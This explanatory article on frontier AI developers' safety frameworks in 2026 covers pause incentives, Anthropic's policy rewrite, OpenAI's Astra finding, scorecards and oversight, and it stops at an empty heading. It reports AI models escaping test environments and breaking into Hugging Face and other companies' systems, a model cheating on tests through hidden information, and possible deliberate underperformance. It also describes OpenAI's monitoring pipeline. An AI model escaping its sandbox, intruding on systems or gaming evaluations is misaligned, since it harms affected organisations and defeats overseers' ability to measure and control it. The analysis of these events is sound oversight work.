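A game with invented numbers shows how this works. Two companies, Careful and Rival, each have a new model that needs six more months of safety work. Each can pause to do the work or continue without it. If both continue, each earns 50. If both pause, each earns 45, because sales start later. If only one pauses, it earns 20 and the other earns 80.

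A catastrophe would cost each company 200. The chance of one is 10% if both continue, 9% if only one does and 1% if neither does. One company's pause barely reduces the risk, because a criminal can simply use the other company's model. The expected loss for each company is therefore 20, 18 or 2, and subtracting it from earnings gives these results:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
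| **Careful pauses** | Careful 43, Rival 43 | Careful 2, Rival 62 |
| **Careful continues** | Careful 62, Rival 2 | Careful 30, Rival 30 |

Whatever Rival does, Careful does better by continuing. It gets 62 instead of 43 if Rival pauses, and 30 instead of 2 if Rival continues. Rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get 30, although both would prefer the 43 they'd get by pausing together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If Careful alone keeps a promise to pause, it gets 2 and the chance of catastrophe falls by only one percentage point.

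Now suppose a law imposes a fine of 40 on any company that continues. A company that continues alone gets 22 instead of 62, and if both continue, each gets −10 instead of 30. Pausing is now the better choice whatever the other company does, so both pause. Each gets 43, and the chance of catastrophe is 1%.

Without a law, the companies could sign an agreement, but each would gain 19 by secretly breaking it. The agreement might also be illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that US antitrust law could treat a joint slowdown as a deal between competitors to restrict output.

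A clear lead can make a pause worthwhile even without a law. If Rival needs another year to build a comparable model, Careful loses few customers by waiting six months. Suppose Careful earns 80 if it continues and 75 if it pauses, before counting the risk of catastrophe. Only Careful has a dangerous model, so pausing cuts that risk from 9% to 1%. Careful's expected payoff is then 62 if it continues and 73 if it pauses.

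Anthropic put a similar idea into version 3.0. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise ends if Anthropic loses its lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it promises to do at least as well, delaying if necessary.

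Both promises require evidence about models that rivals keep secret. Karnofsky describes this part of the policy as a signal of intentions and doesn't expect it to solve the coordination problem. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race. But being ahead would not trigger the delay if a rival might soon catch up.

#### Does a lone pause help the rest of the world?

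The game shows why a lone pause hurts the company, but not why it would be bad for everyone else. If a catastrophe would do 10,000 worth of harm to the rest of the world, lowering its chance from 10% to 9% is worth 100 to the world, far more than the 28 that Careful gives up. Anthropic says it wants the benefits of its models to exceed their harms for the world at large, so it needs the stronger claim that a lone pause would leave the world no safer. It argues that a developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence others.

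The evidence that a leading company influences its rivals is mixed. Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's measures, including its safety framework. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November but judges that they fall short of the pledge. Less demanding measures seem to spread, while a more intrusive one spread only in part. This supports the claim that a leading company can influence others, but it doesn't show how much influence a company would lose by pausing for six months.

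Karnofsky thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. In the game, Rival would then ignore the risk of catastrophe. It would get 50 if both companies continued and 45 if both paused, so it would refuse a joint pause even if it trusted Careful completely. The fine of 40 would still deter Rival, which with the fine would get 40 by continuing alone and 45 by pausing. Karnofsky's view therefore weakens the case for voluntary agreements and strengthens the case for a law.

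A lone pause might also alarm governments into acting, an effect the numbers don't include. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal. Karnofsky expects it would look like crying wolf, because companies may spend a long time in a "grey zone" where they can't show whether the risk is low or high. For example, Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of whether they could help with biological weapons, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause may one day be the best option but doesn't want to commit to one in advance.

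His prediction depended on the politics of February 2026, which changed quickly. By September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Altman and Elon Musk had joined a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development. The two leading companies have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused some training in August, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in November. These delays show that a developer can stop for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals. They don't refute Karnofsky, because they are much shorter than the pause of several years that he feared the old policy might require.

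### The temptation to misjudge a model

Anthropic's old policy would have required it to protect its models from state-backed thieves once they crossed the next thresholds. Its leaders thought the models might well do so within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

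Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. If saying so means a pause that costs $10 billion, its managers have a strong reason to ask for one more test, and the staff who run the tests know it. If saying so means publishing an analysis and spending $50 million on security, the managers have much less reason to put off saying it.

Anthropic's later conduct fits this argument. Nine months after it removed the pause commitment, it announced that it had crossed its threshold for automated research. But AI also became much better at research during those months, so Anthropic might have made the same announcement under the old policy.

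OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows that a company may acknowledge a model's risk even when doing so creates a demanding duty. OpenAI classified the model as Critical although the label required stronger safeguards, and it had already paused some of its work on Astra. Those safeguards were expensive but achievable, which fits Karnofsky's more modest point that a company responds best to a target that is ambitious but within reach. He compares the company to a runner who does better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

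If crossing a threshold has milder consequences, a company can admit to it more easily but has less reason to prepare for it. Karnofsky replies that missing one of the roadmap's public goals would still embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against the staff responsible. He admits that nobody yet knows whether this will work as well as the threat of a pause.

Anthropic could also have reduced the temptation by giving the judgment to someone with no stake in the outcome. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances. Karnofsky explains that suitable reviewers are scarce, and that Anthropic would struggle to answer an unfair review without revealing secrets. Williams and Freund respond that a firm promise to work with outside reviewers would have encouraged more of them to set up. Until more do, Anthropic will mostly be judging itself.

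The new policy also gives Anthropic a reason to conclude that its lead is unclear, because the company promises to delay a highly capable model when it has a clear lead.

### Judgments on version 3.0

Williams and Freund at first saw the rewrite as mostly negative, because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk. Williams and Freund prefer that it dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks. They especially value the risk reports' coverage of models that only employees can use.

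Anthropic also had options between these. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum budget for the roadmap's goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing more. OpenAI's unfinished framework will be an important test of whether this happens.

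In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner whose list of nine criticisms included the loss of the pause commitment. According to Mowshowitz, who reprinted the reply, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own looser ones. Anthropic had its first Mythos models, a more capable class than its earlier ones, in February but didn't release them generally until June. In the meantime, it gave them to selected partners for cyberdefence.

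These decisions are better evidence of caution than a written promise because they were expensive. Anthropic's framework had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so the Mythos delay also suggests that a developer can show restraint without a rule that requires it. But Amodei estimates that Anthropic was several months ahead at the time, which made waiting easier. The delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do with a rival close behind.

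### Lobbying for rules that bind everyone

Anthropic accepts that its argument leads to regulation. It wrote in version 3.0 that the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Williams and Freund thought its lobbying fell short of this argument, although they recognised that the political climate was difficult. A commenter on Karnofsky's post accused him of a "shirking-of-responsibility stance" on regulation.

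Anthropic has since asked for much more. Amodei says the company had already helped to pass SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and had argued for a stronger version. In June 2026 he called for the government to be able to block model releases. In September he wrote that regulating all US frontier companies was the most effective way to slow development, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate.

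Amodei set out more detailed principles on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they include risk assessments before training, independent tests that could lead the government to block a model, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successors. In the game, these proposals would serve the same purpose as the fine, because they would bind Rival as well as Careful.

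A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that later leaked, fits the argument less well. Calvin objected that it would have overridden significant parts of state law while making it very hard for federal officials to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control and thinks slowing down is too weak. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes the opposite complaint, that costly rules would protect large companies from newcomers. The game suggests a rule could help both safety and the leading companies, because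 it prevents a competitor from gaining ground by skipping safety work. The benefit to Anthropic doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the rule.

OpenAI has also asked for common rules, in less detail. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company called for international standards in September, partly to solve collective action problems. Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed each limit, so that cautious developers would not lose out to careless ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the proposal leaves open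 how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

Without enforcement, Careful and Rival would each still gain 19 by breaking the agreement. They might also struggle to catch each other breaking it. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies.

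## Have the frameworks changed what developers do?

Outsiders can compare each company's conduct with its own promises, even though they may struggle to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. A framework has changed practice if a threshold set in advance triggered a burdensome action that the company would not otherwise have taken. This test has three parts, some much easier to check from outside than others.

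The *trigger* is the easiest to check, because frameworks and announcements carry dates. A reader can see whether the threshold predates the model and whether the company tied its action to that threshold. The *cost* is harder to check, because customers notice strict filters but outsiders don't notice a training run that starts six weeks late, and the company is usually the only source for what it had planned. Nobody can observe the *counterfactual*, which is what the company would have done without the framework. The evidence for it is indirect, such as how the company behaved before it had a framework or how it handles dangers the framework leaves out.

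Four decisions come closest to passing:

| Decision | Trigger | Cost | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, through a rule for doubtful cases | Stricter filters and security | Probably later or in a weaker form |
| Limited release of Mythos, February to June 2026 | None, as Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks | Part of a lead of several months | Yes, no rule required it |
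| OpenAI's controls on Astra, August 2026 | Yes for some controls, but not for the two-week pause | Stalled research and extra computing | Partly, because of a break-in in July |
| Anthropic's delayed training, November 2026 | Not on the public dates | At least six weeks and more than 100 reassigned staff | Probably |

### Claude Opus 4 and the rule for doubtful cases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the third of its AI Safety Levels. All its earlier models had run under the second level, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. The third level is also meant to protect the weights from sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had not yet determined whether the model needed the higher level.

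Anthropic acted anyway because its policy required the higher level of protections either if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below one. Suppose a test of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon gives an unclear result. If a policy covers only models that the company has shown to be dangerous, the company can release the model without those protections and keep testing. Under Anthropic's rule, the unclear result was enough to require them, so the company gained nothing by prolonging the argument about the test.

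The protections included the filters that Amodei counts among Anthropic's expensive decisions, although the company has not published their cost. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing the protections when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, because it expected that later models might.

Anthropic argues that the policy made the difference. It wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of version 3.0, that the old policy had made the importance of the safeguards clear across a growing organisation and had sped up the work. This is plausible, since engineers have a good reason to finish a filter when a release depends on it, but the company was making a case for its own policy. OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, when its models approached its High threshold for biology. Both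 frameworks may have worked, or both companies may have reacted to the same evidence that models were becoming dangerous. A leading developer without a framework would make a useful comparison, but by then every large American developer had published at least a draft.

The Center for AI Safety (2025), a non-profit, said the release showed the danger of relying on voluntary governance. The threshold did trigger demanding protections, but Anthropic had loosened the third level's protection against insiders that same month, shortly before it had to apply it. In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third, but the policy in force in May 2025 contained no public definition.

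### A longer delay without a threshold

Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos models from February to June 2026 was probably more expensive. Its stated reason, quoted in Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, was a "large increase in capabilities". Meanwhile, selected partners used Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software, a programme that Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts at more than $100 million. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

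Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on the model's safety report, the company found a low risk of catastrophe from every danger it assessed under the policy, so the policy would have allowed a general release.

Anthropic had done something similar before it had a policy. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was. OpenAI has also delayed a model without mentioning a threshold. In July 2025 it postponed its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run, for a second time. Altman said the company needed more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. These delays weaken the case that the framework influenced Opus 4,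 since a company willing to delay a model when no rule required it might well have added the filters anyway.

Epoch AI reports that sceptics doubt the Mythos delay was necessary, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and its launch led to no catastrophe. But one uneventful launch is weak evidence about a rare danger, and OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February.

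The months-long delay also applied only to customers. Anthropic opened Mythos to its own staff for agentic work on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. In a forum discussion started by the user joanv, one participant inferred from the safety report that the company had spent about 24 hours checking the model's alignment beforehand. That inference rests on a few dates, and Anthropic may have learned a good deal about the model during training.

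### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. No monitoring was running on the model involved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

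OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was its staff's use of frontier models and its largest reinforcement learning runs. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools.

Safety frameworks leave a gap during testing. Testers try to bring out everything a model can do, often with its filters switched off, so the test may be the most dangerous point in the model's development so far. It also takes place before the company knows which safeguards its framework requires. OpenAI's strictest rules on safeguards during development begin at its Critical level, and as of July it had never placed a model there. OpenAI wrote in September that, judging by later tests, the safeguards already on its released products would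 have prevented the break-in.

Other developers soon found similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, Meta reported a case on 5 August, and Google acknowledged on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. All four developers had published frameworks that committed them to testing for dangerous abilities, and each break-in happened during such testing or other evaluations.

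### Astra reaches OpenAI's highest level

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the strongest case for the frameworks. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The finding triggered a rule about safeguards during development that had been in the company's *Preparedness Framework* for more than a year.

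Because the announcement came less than three weeks after the company had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in, much of the press coverage treated the two as one story. Separating them matters for the trigger, since Astra played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's posts from August and September make it possible to sort most of the measures by cause:

| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
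| Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or reaching the internet, then restored this case by case | The break-in |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release | The break-in |
| Monitored all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the break-in |
| Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | The Astra finding |
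| Extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools | The Astra finding |
| Held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August | Both |

The best-known measure, the two-week pause, therefore does not count as an effect of the threshold. OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the break-in to make its systems more secure. The measures that do count are narrower, but on 18 August, 11 days after the finding, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold because their environments did not yet meet the new standard.

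The monitoring starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, its staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

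OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is too high, because the 20% applies only to the monitored work. If that work took 40% of OpenAI's chips, monitoring it would take another 8%. Most of the extra computing doesn't result from the Critical threshold, since the requirement starts with models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

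On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders access later. It warned ordinary customers that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

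In the same post, OpenAI declared the safeguards good enough for release, 25 days after the first warning. As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had not said beforehand what refusal rate would be sufficient, so an outsider can't tell whether it would have waited longer if Astra had refused only 80%.

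On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. The halt shows that staff could still stop a product that was about to earn money. It also suggests the company's confidence four weeks earlier was premature, at least for the version it later tried to launch.

OpenAI would surely have tightened its security in August without any framework, because its models had just broken into another company. The company said the changes were not solely a response to the break-in, the Free Press Journal reports, and Altman wrote that it had always said it would act if abilities outstripped safety. The framework plausibly added the extra layer for Astra and the public label. Without a defined Critical level, an excellent hacking score would have been one more result in an internal report, and OpenAI would have had less reason to announce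 it within a day.

### The people who apply the rules

A framework also needs staff with the time and authority to apply it. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had, at the end of July, disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

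Some of the disagreement is about the word "disbanded". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The concern in the original article was that no single team now sees the risks as a whole. However, OpenAI reached and published its finding on Astra about a week after the reported change, so at least one part of the process still worked. That finding doesn't show whether a single team would have noticed the unmonitored tests in July, but the old arrangement was presumably still in place when they ran.

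David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. Robinson called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports, and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson had an unusually close view of how the company turned test results into public conclusions, but outsiders can't easily check either Robinson's judgment of the culture or the company's reply. OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers that month, in a dispute that had more to do with its dealings with outside evaluators.

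### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026 Anthropic crossed its own threshold for automated research and announced a delay in training its next model. It looks like an if-then rule at work, but the dates don't fit:

- On 26 October, in the filing for its share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.
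- In early November, an amended filing said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, another amendment said that it had met the threshold, as Zinner recounts.
- On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January instead of November.

Anthropic had thus decided on a delay at least two weeks before it declared the threshold met. After the February rewrite, its policy didn't call for a delay either. According to GovAI, Anthropic's only unilateral commitment for this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its shares began trading. That report is consistent with Anthropic pursuing the roadmap goals and monitoring its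 research more closely, but it doesn't connect the policy to the delay.

In 2025 the policy spelled out which protections would be compulsory, so when Anthropic prepared early for Opus 4, it was preparing for a known requirement. It had no such list to prepare for in 2026, though a defender of the policy could say that it again saw the threshold coming and acted early. METR, which saw data that Anthropic withheld from the public, thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Amodei attributed the 2026 delay to a higher standard of safety and said that no incident had prompted it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November to publish a report on where the company stands against its policy, which may clarify how the policy and the delay are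 connected.

By Anthropic's account, the delay took considerable staff and effort. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

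Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* answers that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that nobody outside will see the training start. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the share sale, so the products customers were waiting for did not slip. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although Anthropic joined a stock index that day and funds that track the index had to buy. Even this critic believes that something moved, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The filing is better evidence than the essay because investors can sue over it and because it describes the delay as a risk to the business rather than as an achievement.

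Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous abilities. Their median estimate was two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working on better methods while the run waits, and the model that starts training in January can use what they discover.

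The same forecasters think Anthropic's other new measure could matter more. The company will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve its successors. If it kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei has called the wait an experiment.

The action may have been costly and useful despite its small effect on timing. The forecast counts the days of delay but not what Anthropic did with them, such as making its weights harder to steal. Still, the forecast limits how much we can expect from a delay of this kind. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development.

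It is especially hard to tell what Anthropic would have done without its framework, because it has other reasons to be careful. Amodei writes that many employees joined because the company had a reputation for some responsible practice, and that recruits are asked to tell the firms they turned down about it. The benefit to hiring can therefore make up for the burden of a safety measure. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes constrained by circumstances in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

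### Cheap promises, broken

Developers have also broken promises that would have been easy to keep, such as publishing a document by a fixed date. That is the easiest kind of commitment to check, and it takes no judgment about whether a model is dangerous.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories still without one that December were about ten months late. xAI published a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Reports on individual models have been late too. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a first model card for it about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

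A late report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. Google and OpenAI do test their models, and a team may finish testing before a launch and write the report afterward. But outsiders who get the report three weeks late can't object until many people are already using the model. The late reports also give reason to doubt that companies will keep more expensive promises, since in 2025 the embarrassment of missing a deadline was not enough to make several of them publish on time.

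### What scorecards can measure

Individual cases can be picked to suit an argument, so some researchers have scored many companies against the same list. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines promises that sixteen companies made to President Biden's administration from 2023 onwards. These promises are older and broader than safety frameworks. They include testing models before release and protecting their weights, but also watermarking AI-generated content and supporting research on society's problems.

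The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. With a language model's help, they searched for documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a point where a document showed that the company had kept that part of its promise. This produced 480 scores across 16 companies.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, a commitment scored on three questions. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

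But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. Suppose one company gives just 30 employees access to its weights, watches them closely and publishes nothing, because a description of its defences might help a thief. Another publishes a page about its strict access rules and then lets them lapse. The first scores zero out of three and the second scores three, even though the second company's weights would be easier to steal. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight commitments, and that security could be a good reason for silence. They also note that some signatories largely don't develop models, so the promise to protect weights hardly applies to them.

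High scores, conversely, may overstate the effect of a company's promises, because the study can't separate that effect from existing habits. OpenAI may deserve its 83%, but a large software company might take many of the actions that earned points anyway, such as paying outsiders who report security flaws. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it and explain what they changed because of it. The evidence also predates every decision discussed above, from Opus 4 to Astra.

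The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build self-improving AI, publishes a broader scorecard called the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and plans for controlling much more capable AI. The panel used public documents and questionnaire answers from the companies that replied. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower. No company got more than a D for its plans for controlling much more capable AI.

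The index considers test results and how companies treat whistleblowers, as well as documents. But a company that publishes little gives the graders little to reward, so a low grade can reflect secrecy as well as carelessness. A high grade doesn't guarantee good conduct either. The three best-graded companies all later disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

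Incident counts also depend on disclosure, though they seem to reflect conduct more closely than document counts do. A developer that never searched its records would have reported no break-ins. Anthropic found its three cases by going back through 141,000 test runs, and Google disclosed its own after the Wall Street Journal made inquiries.

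## Who checks the developers' own risk assessments?

Judging whether a company has correctly estimated how dangerous its next model is takes technical skill and access to evidence that developers keep secret. A newspaper can push a company to admit a break-in, but it can't make this judgment. Several kinds of people now do this work, and they differ mainly in how much of that evidence they see.

| Who checks | What they see | What they can catch | What they tend to miss |
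|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who did not write the assessment | In principle, everything the company has | Errors in tests and gaps in the argument | Dangers that nobody there has thought of |
| The board | A report that staff prepared | Conflicts with the company's policy or interests | Technical mistakes and anything staff left out |
| Outsiders who test a finished model | The model, sometimes without its filters | Dangerous abilities | Events during training and internal use |
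| Outsiders who review a full risk assessment | The unredacted text, some data and some staff | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Evidence that the company didn't collect or share |
| Outsiders who work inside the company | Internal systems and staff, for weeks or months | Incidents and weak safeguards | Whatever the agreed scope excludes |

### What insiders miss

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report corrected a mistake that its own reviewers had missed in February. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. This affected 133 million conversations, according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report had left these platforms out of its analysis. Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as low instead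 of very low.

The reviewers could have found the gap, since the platforms belonged to their own company. They missed it because nobody had listed the platforms as places where harm might occur. In April, an outsider's tip alerted Anthropic to a second problem there. Contractors had obtained a digital key and were using Anthropic's models for work nobody had assigned. One of those models, Mythos Preview, ran without its biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

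Anthropic also had Claude review the report's assessment of misalignment and published the review. Claude may well spot a gap in an argument, but if it had hidden goals, its opinion of the assessment could not be trusted.

A board can replace the chief executive and ask questions that a launch team would rather avoid, such as why a release can't wait a month. But directors mostly depend on information from staff. A director who read the February report carefully would have found a rating of "very low" and no discussion of the contractors' platforms.

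Anthropic chose to publish these mistakes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he came to value the reports because they contain alarming facts that the company didn't have to disclose, assuming it isn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public version can't test that assumption, but an outsider who sees the complete text can at least compare it with the public version.

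### Government tests of finished models

In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*.

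Companies give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its staff can test them in classified settings, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The safeguards get in the way of testing because a filter that blocks a question about nerve agents also hides whether the model can answer it. In a classified setting, a government weapons expert can check the answer against secret information, while a private tester may not know whether it would work.

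Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also tests models before release, by agreement with developers. In 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Claude. The institute has published its testing software, so other researchers can run similar tests.

Testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. A government tester who received one of the models that broke into Hugging Face could have measured how well it hacked, but would not have learned that OpenAI failed to monitor the test.

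A model's behavior during testing may also make the results inaccurate. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on hard tests by accessing hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Testers will overestimate a model's abilities if they miss cheating and underestimate them if they miss deliberate underperformance.

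### METR's review of the August report

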